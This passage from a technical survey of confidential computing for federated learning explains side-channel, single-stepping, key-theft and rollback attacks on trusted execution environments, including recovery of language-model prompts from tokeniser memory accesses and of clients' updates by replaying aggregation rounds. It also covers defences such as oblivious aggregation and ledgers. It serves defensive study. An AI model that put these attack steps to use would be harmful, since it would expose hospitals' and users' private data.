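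The accuracy results also need some caution. Zhang and colleagues write that Sentinel was the most accurate system under attacks meant only to damage the model, but one of their tables gives Krum 88.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and Sentinel 67.4 per cent. The Krum figure may be a misprint, since no other method reached 70 per cent on that dataset. On a Raspberry Pi, the logging added 8.7 to 20 per cent to training time.

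Sentinel and VerifiableFL assume different attackers. Sentinel trusts the privileged software that controls the device's memory, so it suits an honest owner whose device someone else has broken into. VerifiableFL assumes that the participant controls the operating system and the hypervisor, so it is much better suited to a dishonest hospital or bank.

### Poisoned data in a correct program

Suppose a bank labels some of its own fraudulent transactions as legitimate before training begins. It commits to this dataset, runs the approved code, adds the right amount of noise and sends the result unaltered. Every signature is valid and every edge is present, but the model learns to overlook that kind of fraud. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude this attack. Horizen Labs' *Verifiable Federated Learning* similarly distinguishes checking that a client trained as agreed from checking that its data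 meets certain conditions.

A group can attest to some checks on the data. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, an exclave ran a classifier over each client's text and removed abusive passages. This took 257 seconds and added 2 per cent to the GPT-2 run. The record proves that the classifier ran, but not that it caught every abusive passage, and no such filter can verify that a bank's fraud labels are true.

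The aggregator can also use a rule that resists outliers, and its record proves that it applied the rule. Suppose five banks send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −3.0 for the same weight. The false value pulls the mean down to −0.44, but the median is 0.2. Such rules generally need an honest majority. They also penalise honest participants with unusual data, because a hospital that treats rare diseases may send updates that look like an attack. But in seven of eight tests by Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor succeeded more often with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, than with plain averaging.

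Those attackers, however, could send any numbers they liked, including ones chosen to get past the rule. An attested client has to find data that makes the approved program produce the harmful update, which is probably harder. The commitment also stops it from changing the poisoned data during training. If investigators later suspect the bank, they can demand the dataset and the random number, recompute the hash, and compare the labels with what the bank knew at the time.

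## What memory accesses reveal about clients' updates: Olive

In VerifiableFL, the aggregator's host can read every update, so each hospital has to add its own noise. An ordinary TEE prevents the host from reading updates by keeping them encrypted in memory, but the host can still observe which parts of memory the aggregator reads and writes. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023) showed that when clients compress their updates in a common way, these observations can reveal what kind of data a client holds. They also designed Olive, an aggregator whose memory accesses don't depend on the updates.

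### How a host follows memory accesses

A host can follow a program in a TEE because it still manages the machine's memory, handles its interrupts and shares its caches.

A hostile hypervisor can use page faults to track which 4-kilobyte pages a program uses. It first marks the program's pages as absent. When the program touches one, the processor stops the program and reports the page to the hypervisor. The hypervisor records the page, makes it available, marks the previous one as absent again and lets the program continue. This produces an ordered list of the pages the program used. Intel TDX does not let the hypervisor edit a protected virtual machine's page tables, but the TDX Module offers functions to block and unblock pages, which hypervisors need for tasks such as moving a running virtual machine. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used these functions to obtain the same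 kind of list.

Caches give a finer view because they store memory in lines of 64 bytes. In the classic attack, the host fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the program run and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the program used that part of the cache and pushed the host's data out. Hornetz and colleagues found a more precise signal on TDX. A host that tries to read a protected address gets only a fixed pattern, but the attempt takes longer if the program has recently read the line containing that address, and longer still if it has written to it.

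In single-stepping, the host sets a timer to interrupt the program after every instruction. It can then check the cache after each instruction, or count the instructions between two page faults to tell which branch of the code the program took. *SEV-Step* (2023) demonstrated reliable single-stepping of SEV-SNP machines. *CounterSEVeillance* combined single-stepping with the processor's performance counters, which record events such as branches, and found 228 kinds of event that a hostile hypervisor could read on fully patched systems.

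### Why the positions in an update matter

An aggregator that receives full updates reads each client's numbers in order and adds them to the running total at the same positions. The addresses it accesses don't depend on the numbers, so the host learns only the size of the model and the number of clients. Kato and colleagues call these updates dense and prove that adding them reveals nothing through memory accesses.

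To save bandwidth, many systems have each client send only the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, a method known as top-$k$ sparsification. This can cut traffic by a factor of ten to a thousand or more. The client sends each entry as a position and a value, and the aggregator adds the value to the total at that position, so the memory addresses it accesses now depend on the update.

Suppose a model with ten weights classifies scans as malignant or benign, and two hospitals each send their three largest changes.

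| | Changes sent | Positions the aggregator writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | +0.9 at 2, −0.7 at 5, +0.4 at 9 | 2, 5, 9 |
| Hospital B | +0.3 at 2, −0.5 at 4, +0.6 at 7 | 2, 4, 7 |

The host can't read the values, but it sees writes to positions 2, 5, 9, 2, 4 and 7. It also sees which hospital's data the aggregator was reading at the time, so it can link the first three positions to hospital A.

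To interpret the positions, the host takes public scans with known labels and computes the current model's gradient on each class. Say the three largest entries are at positions 2, 5 and 8 for malignant scans, and at 1, 4 and 7 for benign ones. The host can compare these sets with each hospital's positions by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared positions divided by the number in either set:

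$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

Hospital A scores 2/4 = 0.5 for malignant and 0 for benign. Hospital B scores 1/5 = 0.2 for malignant and 2/4 = 0.5 for benign. The host concludes that A trained mainly on malignant scans and B mainly on benign ones. (A real host would see cache lines, each holding 16 four-byte weights, so it could not tell these ten positions apart. Real models fill thousands of lines.)

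This is a particular problem for TEEs because their ability to handle top-$k$ updates is one of the reasons to use them. Cryptographic secure aggregation hides each update with masks that cancel in the sum, which works only if clients send the same positions, while a TEE can add up updates with different positions. Adding noise for differential privacy inside the TEE doesn't prevent the leak, because the noise protects the published model and the host has already seen the memory writes.

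### How well the attack worked

Kato and colleagues assumed a server that runs the training as agreed but tries to learn about its clients. Each client holds data from only some of the classes, and the server tries to identify those classes using the model from every round, a labelled test set and a record of the aggregator's memory accesses. The researchers tested this attack on three sets of images and one of shopping records, with models of 45,000 to 202,000 weights. By default there were 1,000 clients, of whom a tenth took part in each of three rounds and sent the largest 10 per cent of the entries in their updates.

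The attack worked best when clients held few classes and sent few entries. On CIFAR100, which has 100 image classes, each client held two. Accuracy was low when clients sent the default 10 per cent of their entries. At 1.25 per cent, the attacker identified the classes with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and at 0.3 per cent it almost always succeeded. Stronger compression saves bandwidth but reveals more, because the remaining positions are more characteristic of the client's data. When clients held more classes, the attacker was less likely to identify all of them, but its best guess was still usually correct.

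On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack worked about as well with 100 labelled images as with the full test set of 10,000. Observing cache lines instead of exact positions barely changed the attack's results on CIFAR10, a set of images with ten classes. Simple Jaccard similarity did about as well as a neural network on every dataset except MNIST.

These results probably overstate the risk to a typical hospital, which treats many conditions and would hold data from most classes. The experiments also gave the attacker a complete list of positions instead of recording one from a running enclave. TDXRay has since shown that a host can obtain traces this complete from real programs, so the skewed data in the experiments is the more important limitation.

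Clients could avoid the leak by sending randomly chosen entries, whose positions do not depend on their data. But this makes the model less accurate, particularly when clients send less than 1 per cent of the entries.

### Adding updates obliviously

An algorithm is oblivious if its memory accesses don't depend on its data. Formally, for any two inputs $I$ and $I'$ of the same length,

$$\mathrm{Accesses}(I) \overset{\delta}{\equiv} \mathrm{Accesses}(I')$$

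which means that the distributions of the two access sequences differ by at most $\delta$. For Olive's algorithms $\delta$ is zero.

For every pair it receives, a simple oblivious aggregator rewrites every position in the model but changes only the value at the position the pair refers to. A conditional-move instruction chooses between the old and new values inside the processor's registers, where the host can't see the choice. In the example, six pairs and ten positions take 60 writes. If the host can see only which cache line is accessed, touching one weight per line is enough, which makes the method up to 16 times faster.

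Kato and colleagues also designed a faster method based on sorting, which would handle the two hospitals' updates as follows.

1. The enclave adds a zero for each of the ten positions to the six pairs, so that every position appears at least once. This makes 16 pairs.
2. It sorts them by position with a bitonic sort, which compares the same places in the same order whatever they contain. For 16 pairs this takes 80 comparisons. Position 2 now appears three times in a row, with values 0.9, 0.3 and 0 in some order.
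3. It passes through the list once, adding up neighbours with the same position. The last pair for position 2 receives the total of 1.2, and the other two become dummies with a very large position number. The enclave rewrites every pair in the same way, so the host can't see where one position ends and the next begins.
4. It sorts again, which moves the six dummies to the end. The first ten pairs are the combined update.

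With $n$ clients, $k$ entries per client and $d$ weights in the model, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Order of work | Do accesses depend on the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding dense updates | $nd$ | No |
| Adding top-$k$ updates directly | $nk$ | Yes |
| Rewriting the whole model for each pair | $nkd$ | No |
| Sorting | $(nk + d)\log^2(nk + d)$ | No |

For 100 clients that each send 1 per cent of a million weights, rewriting takes about 63 billion writes, even with the saving for cache lines, while sorting takes about 480 million comparisons. In Kato and colleagues' tests, sorting was only about ten times as fast as rewriting, because rewriting moves through memory in order, which suits the cache, and sorting jumps between distant addresses. Sorting finished in a few seconds on a desktop processor with SGX. Adding dense updates from the same clients would take only 100 million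 additions, so Olive saves bandwidth but requires more computation on the server.

The SGX machine had 96 megabytes of protected memory, and sorting slowed down sharply once the data no longer fitted. With 10,000 clients and a model of 50,890 weights, aggregation took 290 seconds. Splitting the clients into groups of about 100 and adding up one group's updates at a time cut this to about 10 seconds.

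The protection does not change the combined update, so it does not reduce accuracy. But a model with a million weights is small. If running time grows with the number of comparisons, each round for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would take more than ten minutes under the same conditions, though a newer processor with more protected memory might be faster.

Kato and colleagues also considered oblivious RAM (ORAM), a general-purpose store that hides which item a program accesses, for instance by moving items to random places after each use. It was more than ten times slower than sorting, because ORAM normally relies on some private memory and the only private memory in an SGX enclave is its registers. They also considered adding enough dummy accesses to make the access pattern differentially private, but the number of dummies grows with $k$ times $d$, so this would add more overhead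 than hiding the pattern completely.

### Counting frequent entries on AMD machines

Other private computations leak in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues used SNPeek to examine one of them, a Google program for finding frequent entries. It counts reports in a table, adds noise to each count and publishes only the entries whose noisy counts are high enough.

The researchers compared a run on ten reports of "normal.com" with a run in which the last report was "embarrassing.com". Adding the new address to the table takes the program through more code, and the noise step then has one more count to process. The host could see both differences in the page faults, so it could tell that someone had reported the rare address, even though the program would almost certainly leave that address out of its published results.

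A host can make this attack more effective by submitting reports from fake clients. In a smaller version of the program, the researchers submitted 99 fake reports of one address and then a single real report. They trained a simple classifier on traces from runs where the real client reported the same address and runs where it reported a different one, and the classifier distinguished the two cases without error.

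They then added a random number of dummy entries, so that the number of steps no longer gave the answer away. If everything the host observes satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, an attacker choosing between two equally likely values is right with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{4} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this bound is about 52.6 per cent, and the program needs only about 200 dummies on average. The defence worked for the noise step but failed for the counting step, where a classifier based on how often the program used each page exceeded the bound. The dummies hide a single number, but the host sees a whole pattern of accesses. Kato and colleagues rejected noise for a similar reason.

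An oblivious program may also need changes when it moves to another processor. On AMD's SEV-SNP machines, a host that can see when encrypted memory changes may be able to tell a real update from a dummy write that leaves the value unchanged.

### Prompts recovered from a tokeniser

Hornetz and colleagues applied page and cache observations to language models running in TDX virtual machines. Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into short pieces and looks up each piece's number in a large table. The part of the table it reads depends on the piece. Most models' vocabularies are public, so a host that knows where each entry is in memory can reconstruct the text from the sequence of reads.

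The host first has to locate the entries by sending its own prompts and watching which pages they use. This took about six hours for Meta's Llama 3.2, but the layout stays the same until the program restarts. Once it has located the entries, the host needs to observe each user's prompt only once.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
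| Prompts recovered exactly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Invented user profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The prompts were single-sentence questions, and the researchers used another language model to clean up the recovered text. They did not do this for the profiles, which contained names, addresses and card details. The similarity score counts the characters that would have to change.

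Running the model on a confidential GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenisation usually runs on the main processor. Hornetz and colleagues tested only inference, but a server that tokenises clients' private text for training performs the same kind of lookup and is probably vulnerable too. An attacker could locate the entries by submitting text through fake clients.

In its announcement about *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following Intel's guidance on side channels. This is true of the tokeniser, whose table Hornetz and colleagues replaced with an oblivious one. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, a small part of the time a language model needs to answer a short prompt. *OTRO* (2026) also proposes oblivious memory as the defence. However, developers have to find and rewrite every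 part of a program whose memory accesses depend on private data. *OBELIX* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025), a compiler extension, does this automatically for both code and data, but it slows programs down considerably.

### Countermeasures to single-stepping

Intel has built defences against single-stepping into both of its TEEs, and researchers have got around each of them.

In TDX, interrupts go to the TDX Module before they reach the hypervisor. The module checks how far the virtual machine has advanced and how long it has run. If the machine may have executed only one instruction and ran for fewer than 4,096 clock ticks, the module treats this as a possible attack. It then lets the machine execute a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the hypervisor.

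Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, defeated this defence in two ways. They used the host's control of the processor's frequency to make one instruction appear to take a normal length of time, so the module never reacted. They also found that the defence leaves traces in the cache that reveal how many instructions it allowed to run. According to Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) announcement, version 1.5.06 of the module fixes the timing problem, but Intel considers instruction counting outside the defence's scope.

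Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then broke the improved version in *TDXploit* (2025). They used their own virtual machine to work out the defence's internal state, which let them predict how many instructions it would allow. Their single-stepping was more than 99.99 per cent accurate, better than on a machine with no defence.

SGX takes a different approach, called AEX-Notify. After each interrupt, the enclave loads the code and data that its next instruction needs, so the instruction finishes too quickly for a timer to hit it reliably. A random delay is meant to hide whether an interrupt arrived during this preparation or after it. Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025), in *AEX-NStep*, ran a second program on the same processor core and could tell these cases apart from how much the two programs slowed each other down. They could no longer stop the enclave after exactly one instruction,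 but they extracted a signing key by counting interrupts.

When Wichelmann and colleagues surveyed such defences for OBELIX, they knew of none proposed for AMD's SEV or Arm's equivalent technology. Even a perfect defence would not stop TDXRay, which uses only page and cache observations. Those observations would also be enough for the attack on sparse updates.

### When a leak also breaks integrity

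A host that learns which positions Hospital A updated knows something about the hospital's patients, but the aggregator still computes the correct sum. The measurement in the aggregator's attestation report is still accurate, and the other hospitals can rely on the model as much as before.

Olive's protections depend on the enclave's keys staying secret. The enclave shares an encryption key with each client. If the host obtained Hospital A's key, it could decrypt A's updates and encrypt a false update that the enclave would accept as A's. Kato and colleagues suggest that the enclave sign each new model, so that a malicious server cannot send clients a model altered to make their updates reveal more. A host with the signing key could sign the altered model itself. In both cases, the approved program would keep running with the same measurement.

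Single-stepping is especially useful for stealing keys, because small differences in how a program handles a secret number can be enough. Wilke and colleagues attacked ECDSA, a common signature scheme. To sign a message with hash $h$, the signer picks a secret random number $k$, derives a public value $r$ from it, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. Since $h$, $r$ and $s$ are known, anyone who learns $k$ for one signature can solve for $d$. Partial information about $k$ from many signatures also suffices. Two widely used libraries, wolfSSL and OpenSSL, executed slightly different instructions depending on $k$, and Wilke and colleagues recovered keys from both. *TELESCOPE* recovered a private key for RSA, another common scheme, from a TDX machine by reading performance counters on the same physical core.

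These keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine. The keys that sign attestation reports matter more, because an attacker who steals one can forge reports. Transient-execution attacks, which exploit instructions that the processor runs ahead of time and then discards, have exposed such keys on SGX.

Key leaks of this kind are easier to fix than leaks of training data. Most programs get their cryptography from a few libraries, whose developers already try to write code that behaves the same way whatever the secret is. The wolfSSL developers fixed their flaw in version 5.6.6, and programs that use the library only need to update it. Aggregators and tokenisers have no shared fix like this, so each system's developers have to make their own code oblivious.

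## Replaying a federated round: rollback attacks and defences

Olive hides which parts of memory the aggregator accesses, but its host can still make the aggregator run the same round twice. The host restarts the enclave from an old copy of its saved state and chooses which messages the enclave receives. It can then compare the two results to work out what a single client sent. The host does not need to break any encryption or change the attested program.

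### How old state passes for current state

When a program reopens a sealed file after a restart, it can check that it wrote the contents itself and that nobody has altered them. An older sealed file passes the same check, and the restarted program has no memory of which file it sealed last. *Chimera* (2026) notes that TEEs still lack what it calls state continuity, the guarantee that a program resumes after an interruption in the state it was in before.

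In *Nimble*, Angel, Basu and colleagues give the example of Signal, a messaging app whose users can recover backed-up keys with a short PIN. A program in a TEE counts wrong guesses and refuses more once they reach a limit. A malicious host could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the file in which the count was zero, and repeat this until it found the PIN.

Running two copies of an enclave at once, which researchers call cloning, has the same effect as restoring an old file. They call both attacks forking because each splits the program's history into two branches. The host can't copy the memory of a running SGX enclave, but it can start as many enclaves from the same program as the machine can hold. These enclaves all derive the same sealing key, so if one seals a secret from a client, the others can open it. Each copy then continues from the same point with different inputs.

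*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined the designs of 72 SGX applications and found 14 that were vulnerable to cloning. Of those 14, three already had protection against rollback, and seven never sealed anything, so there was no old file to restore. None of the seven machine-learning applications among the 72 was vulnerable. But a federated aggregator gives the host more to exploit, because it publishes a new result after every round.

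### Recovering one update from two averages

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, set out what these attacks do to federated learning. Suppose $k$ clients send encrypted updates to an aggregator in a TEE, which publishes their average $G_1$. The host restores the state from before the aggregation and delivers the same messages again, leaving out client $j$'s. The aggregator treats client $j$ as a dropout and publishes the average of the rest, $G_2$. The first average times $k$ is the sum of all the updates, and the second times $k-1$ is the sum without client $j$, so

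$$W_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

where $W_j$ is client $j$'s update. If three clients send 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. Without the third client it is 3, and $3 \times 5 - 2 \times 3 = 9$. Replays without the second and first clients give averages of 5.5 and 6.5, from which the host recovers 4 and 2.

A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers, but the same subtraction works on each of them. One replay per client is enough to expose every client's update in the round. Weighting the average by each client's number of examples does not prevent this if the host knows the example counts, because it can use them in place of the client counts.

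The clients have no reason to suspect an attack. Each sent one encrypted message, and the approved program, with the correct measurement, processed it as designed. The only error was in the program's state, which recorded the round as not yet completed.

### Why noise does not stop a replay

Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the amount of noise depends on how many results the program expects to publish. A host that replays a release can average away fresh noise, which is what Gboard's recovery rule prevents. If each of $r$ replays has fresh noise $z_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the remaining noise is

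$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} z_i\right) = \frac{r\sigma^2}{r^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{r}$$

The standard deviation therefore falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$. In the example with three clients, the sums are 15 and 6. If the aggregator adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each sum, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the third client's 9. Averaging 10,000 replays of each sum reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.14, which makes the 9 clearly visible. The run has actually spent $r$ times the privacy budget $\rho$ that the program recorded.

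Keeping the record of spent budget in a sealed file doesn't help, because the host can roll that file back too. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a program that checks the remaining budget, computes the answer, seals the reduced budget and publishes the answer. For the next query, the host supplies the earlier file, in which the budget is still unspent. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) reports a test of this attack on an SGX program that answered queries about 1,000 records. The attacker started new enclaves with the original budget file, repeated the same query and averaged out the noise.

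Deriving the noise from a sealed seed makes it the same in every repeated run, so averaging gains the host nothing, but Takagi and Hasegawa explain how the host can still remove it. The host forks the round and gives one copy of the enclave the target's update along with zeros from fake clients, and the other copy only zeros. If the target sent 9 and the noise is 7, the copies publish 16 and 7, and subtracting removes the noise exactly. With correlated noise, as in the DP-FTRL method used for Gboard, a repeated round can also reveal the noise from earlier rounds, and with it earlier updates.

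Avoiding sealing and starting again after every crash is also unsafe. The host can tell the clients that the enclave has crashed while secretly running the remaining rounds with fake clients. Those rounds reveal more about the earlier noise, and honest clients can't tell whether the crash is real.

### Replaying Krum

Krum is designed to resist malicious clients by keeping only the update closest to its neighbours. Wu and colleagues describe it as picking the update with the smallest median distance from the rest, while the more usual definition picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. Under both definitions the result is one client's unaltered update, so even a single run reveals that update in full. By replaying the round, the host can find out whose it is and expose other clients' updates.

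Wu and colleagues have the host leave out one client at a time. If the result changes, they conclude that the missing client sent the original result. This inference is not always correct, as an example with four clients shows:

| Updates included | Median distance of each from the others | Krum's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 9 | 3, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 5, 3.5, 5.5 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 9 | 3, 2.5, 4.5 | 5 |
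| 2, 4, 9 | 4.5, 3.5, 6 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 2.5, 1.5, 2 | 4 |

The result changes when the host leaves out either the client that sent 4 or the client that sent 2. Leaving out the client that sent 2 changes it because the distances between the remaining updates then favour 5. The host can rule out the two clients whose absence made no difference, but it needs more evidence to choose between the other two.

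Wu and colleagues also overestimate the number of trials. They reason that finding the first client takes at most $k-1$ trials and that the host then repeats the procedure on the remaining $k-1$ clients. They write this as $T(k) = (k-1)\,T(k-1)$, which gives a bound of $(k-1)!$. For 50 clients that is about $6 \times 10^{62}$ trials, more than anyone could carry out. But the host does not have to redo the later searches for every trial in the first one. It removes each client it has identified and moves on, so the trials add up instead of multiplying:

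$$(k-1) + (k-2) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

For 50 clients this is 1,225 trials. Ambiguous cases like the one in the table would add more. At one minute per trial, the basic search takes less than a day, so the attack is far more practical than the paper's bound suggests.

### Choosing who takes part

The host can also do damage without learning anyone's update. It can drop messages from clients it wants to exclude, and the aggregator will treat them as ordinary dropouts. If the aggregator picks clients at random, the host can roll it back and make it draw again until the selection is one the host wants. Some systems aggregate whatever has arrived after a fixed time, so the host can let through only one client's update, which is then published as the "average".

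Wu and colleagues tested two forms of biased selection on image classifiers. In the first, the host let only 20 clients contribute to each round instead of 50, choosing them at random. In the second, it excluded every client that held a particular kind of image, such as trucks, and the researchers measured accuracy only on images of that kind.

| Attack and dataset | Accuracy with one TEE server | Accuracy with DIST-FL |
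|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 86.6% |
| Fewer clients, FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| One kind of image excluded, CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| One kind of image excluded, FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

The direction of these results is unsurprising, since a model that never trains on trucks will rarely recognise one, but their size is less certain. Wu and colleagues write that they measured accuracy after 30 rounds, yet two of the figures for DIST-FL are identical to those they give for undisturbed training over 1,000 and 500 rounds. The attacker also knew in advance which clients held which images. A host without that knowledge could leave out different groups, compare the resulting models and roll back each time, but the researchers did not test this. They worked out the replay attacks on averaging and Krum only on paper.

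In medicine, biased selection could be hard to spot. If a host always dropped the only children's hospital in a group, the resulting model would work well on adults but fail on children, and the remaining hospitals might have no young patients to reveal the failure.

Wu and colleagues also compared the designs of five earlier systems with both kinds of attack:

| System | Assumption about the server | Biased selection | Replay of aggregation |
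|---|---|---|---|
| Olive, ShuffleFL, Papaya | Follows the protocol but is curious | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| DETA, which splits updates among several TEEs | Some servers are malicious | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Google's 2024 design | Some servers are malicious | Vulnerable | Protected |

The first three do not claim to withstand a server that breaks the rules, so the table shows the limits of their assumptions more than mistakes in their design. Google's key service prevents replay by recording which saved state a program may resume from, and the Gboard system later used the same rule. But the 2024 design does not force the operator to supply every client's data.

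### Counters in hardware

The simplest defence against rollback is a hardware counter that can only go up. Each time the program seals its state to a file, it increments the counter and includes the new value in the file. After a restart, it compares the file's value with the counter, and a lower value shows that the file is old.

Early versions of SGX had such counters. According to Angel and colleagues, each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and heavy use could wear a counter out within days. Neither limit would matter for an aggregator that seals its state once every few minutes. More seriously, a host could often reset the counter simply by removing a battery from the motherboard or reinstalling the TEE's software. A counter also belongs to one machine, so if the machine fails, the program can't safely resume on another. Intel has since withdrawn SGX's counters.

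A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, also has counters. But an enclave cannot verify that the TPM it is communicating with is in the same machine. Takagi and Hasegawa point to the "Cuckoo attack", in which the host connects the enclave to an attacker-controlled TPM in another machine.

Even a reliable counter must be used at the right moment. If a program checks the counter only when loading its state, two copies that load the same current file will both pass. This helps explain how three of the applications that Briongos and colleagues examined could have counters and still be open to cloning. An aggregator is safer if it claims the next number before it publishes a result, so that a second copy finds the number already taken.

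Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which detects copies of an enclave without using a counter. Each enclave monitors part of the processor's cache, as a host does in a cache attack. Copies of the same program monitor the same part, so they disturb one another in a recognisable way. In tests, CloneBuster's F1 score, which reflects both missed copies and false alarms, was as high as 0.99. The system detects copies only if they run at the same time on the same machine, so it does not prevent rollback.

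### Ledgers kept by several machines

If one machine can't reliably keep a record of the latest state, several machines can keep it together. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) proposed that enclaves on different machines keep counters for one another, so that an attacker could break the protection only by resetting all the participating machines to their initial state. Narrator, a later system, uses a similar idea.

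An aggregator could use Nimble, designed at Microsoft Research and several universities, which replaces the counters with an append-only ledger. Its trusted part is a small program called an endorser, which runs in TEEs on several machines and keeps only the latest entry of each ledger.

1. After round 7, the aggregator encrypts its state, stores it on an ordinary disk and sends Nimble a hash of it, numbered 7.
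2. An untrusted coordinator passes the entry to the endorsers. Each endorser checks that 7 is the next number, replaces its latest entry and signs the new one.
3. Once a majority of endorsers have signed, the aggregator publishes the round's result.
4. After a restart, the aggregator sends the endorsers a nonce. They sign it together with their latest entry, and the aggregator accepts only a saved state whose hash matches the entry that a majority signed.

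With three endorsers, a majority is two, and any two majorities share at least one endorser. That endorser has recorded round 7, so it can't sign a statement that round 6 is the latest. Two copies of the aggregator can't both finish round 7 either, because the endorsers accept only one entry with that number.

The host can't roll back the endorsers because they never seal their state. *Chimera* describes the attack this prevents, in which the host rolls back a node after a vote and the node can vote again. An endorser that restarts loses its memory and signing key, so the provider has to replace it. To replace endorsers, a majority of the old ones sign their final state and erase their keys, and the new ones check those signatures before they start work.

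The aggregator can also crash, without any attack, after it has stored its new state but before it has updated the ledger. The saved state's number is then exactly one ahead of the ledger's. Nimble's protocol lets the restarted program detect this and add the missing entry.

In Angel and colleagues' tests, operations took under 3.2 milliseconds with in-memory storage. Writing to a replicated cloud database typically took 30 to 40 milliseconds, and occasionally up to two seconds. These delays are short compared with a federated round. The larger drawbacks are the extra machines and the extra code that users have to trust. Endorsers and the code that checks their signatures total about 2,300 lines of code, compared with 55,500 for CCF, a Microsoft system that runs a full replication protocol inside TEEs. Angel and colleagues took advantage of this small size to prove mathematically that the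 core protocol is safe, though Takagi and Hasegawa note that the proof does not fully cover the replacement of endorsers.

If a majority of endorsers crash together, the ledger stops permanently because no majority remains to confirm the latest state. Customers can agree to start a new ledger from a snapshot, at the risk that the snapshot is out of date. The decision has to be theirs, because a provider that could restart the ledger alone could roll back their state.

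### Agreeing on the inputs: DIST-FL

A ledger can ensure that each round happens only once, but it can't show whether the host dropped some updates beforehand. DIST-FL, Wu and colleagues' own system, adds a check on the inputs. It uses $2f+1$ servers with TEEs, one of which leads each round, and assumes that at most $f$ of their hosts are malicious.

1. The servers choose clients using a random seed that the previous leader recorded in the ledger. The new leader's host therefore can't repeat the draw.
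2. The clients train and send encrypted updates to the servers, not just to the leader.
3. The leader sends the other servers a bitmap, a row of ones and zeros that shows whose updates it has. Any server that holds a missing update forwards it.
4. The leader's TEE waits until $f+1$ servers have confirmed, then aggregates the updates.
5. It adds the encrypted result to the ledger, along with the seed for the next round, and reveals the result only when the ledger has accepted it.

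For example, a system might have five clients and three servers, one of which may be malicious. If the leader's host drops the third client's update, the leader's bitmap will be 11011. Aggregation needs confirmations from two servers, at least one of which is honest. The honest server detects the zero and forwards the third client's update, which restores it to the average. Wu and colleagues call this mechanism proof of input.

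On its own, Nimble works even if every host is malicious, provided the TEEs are secure. Proof of input also needs honest hosts, because a TEE cannot detect a message that never reached it. The honest servers must also have received the update, so clients have to upload it several times, and the attacker must not control the network between them. If one cloud company runs all the servers, these assumptions amount to trusting the company. They are more reasonable if each hospital in a group runs its own server.

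The researchers tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines in three cities, with up to 3,400 clients simulated on the same machines. The experiments that varied or crashed servers used only four to nine of them. The prototype used the Damysus protocol for agreement between servers, although the security argument relies on Nimble.

DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84 per cent accuracy, about twice as long as a single TEE, which reached 84.2 per cent in 1,210 seconds. Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that DIST-FL matches the performance of a single TEE, but this is true only of the accuracy. When the ledger recorded every client's update instead of only the result, each round with a 13-megabyte model took 142 seconds, about 14 times as long as with one TEE.

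In the crash test with nine servers, losing four non-leader servers had almost no effect. Training paused for about a second when the leader failed, and stopped when eight servers failed at the same time.

Wu and colleagues also suggest saving time by letting the leader aggregate as soon as it has enough updates, or by checking the rounds only at the end. Both options weaken the protection, because a leader that doesn't wait for the others can again leave clients out, and a check at the end comes too late to stop a host from learning an update.

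### Auditing by randomly chosen clients

Takagi and Hasegawa, at LY Corporation, need only one server because the clients keep track of the latest state. The enclave seals its noise seed once, at the start, after the clients have agreed on a list of participants. The history of later rounds is stored in a chain of signed records, each containing a hash of the previous one.

1. The server starts a new enclave from the sealed seed and gives it the chain.
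2. The enclave produces an attestation report that includes a nonce and a hash of the latest record. The server forwards the report to the auditors, a group of clients named in that record.
3. Each auditor verifies the report and checks whether it has already signed for the same record. If it has not, it signs the nonce.
4. When enough auditors have signed, the enclave picks the next auditors at random, writes a new record and aggregates the updates.

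To repeat round 7, a host has to show the old chain to the same auditors. The honest ones have already signed for that record and refuse to sign for it again.

Dishonest auditors might sign twice, so the method depends on how many of them the random draw includes. If a group has 129 auditors and the enclave requires 86 signatures per branch, two branches need 172 signatures. Honest auditors sign only once, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign twice. If a tenth of all clients are dishonest, a random group contains about 13 dishonest auditors on average, and the chance of drawing 43 or more is below one in a trillion.

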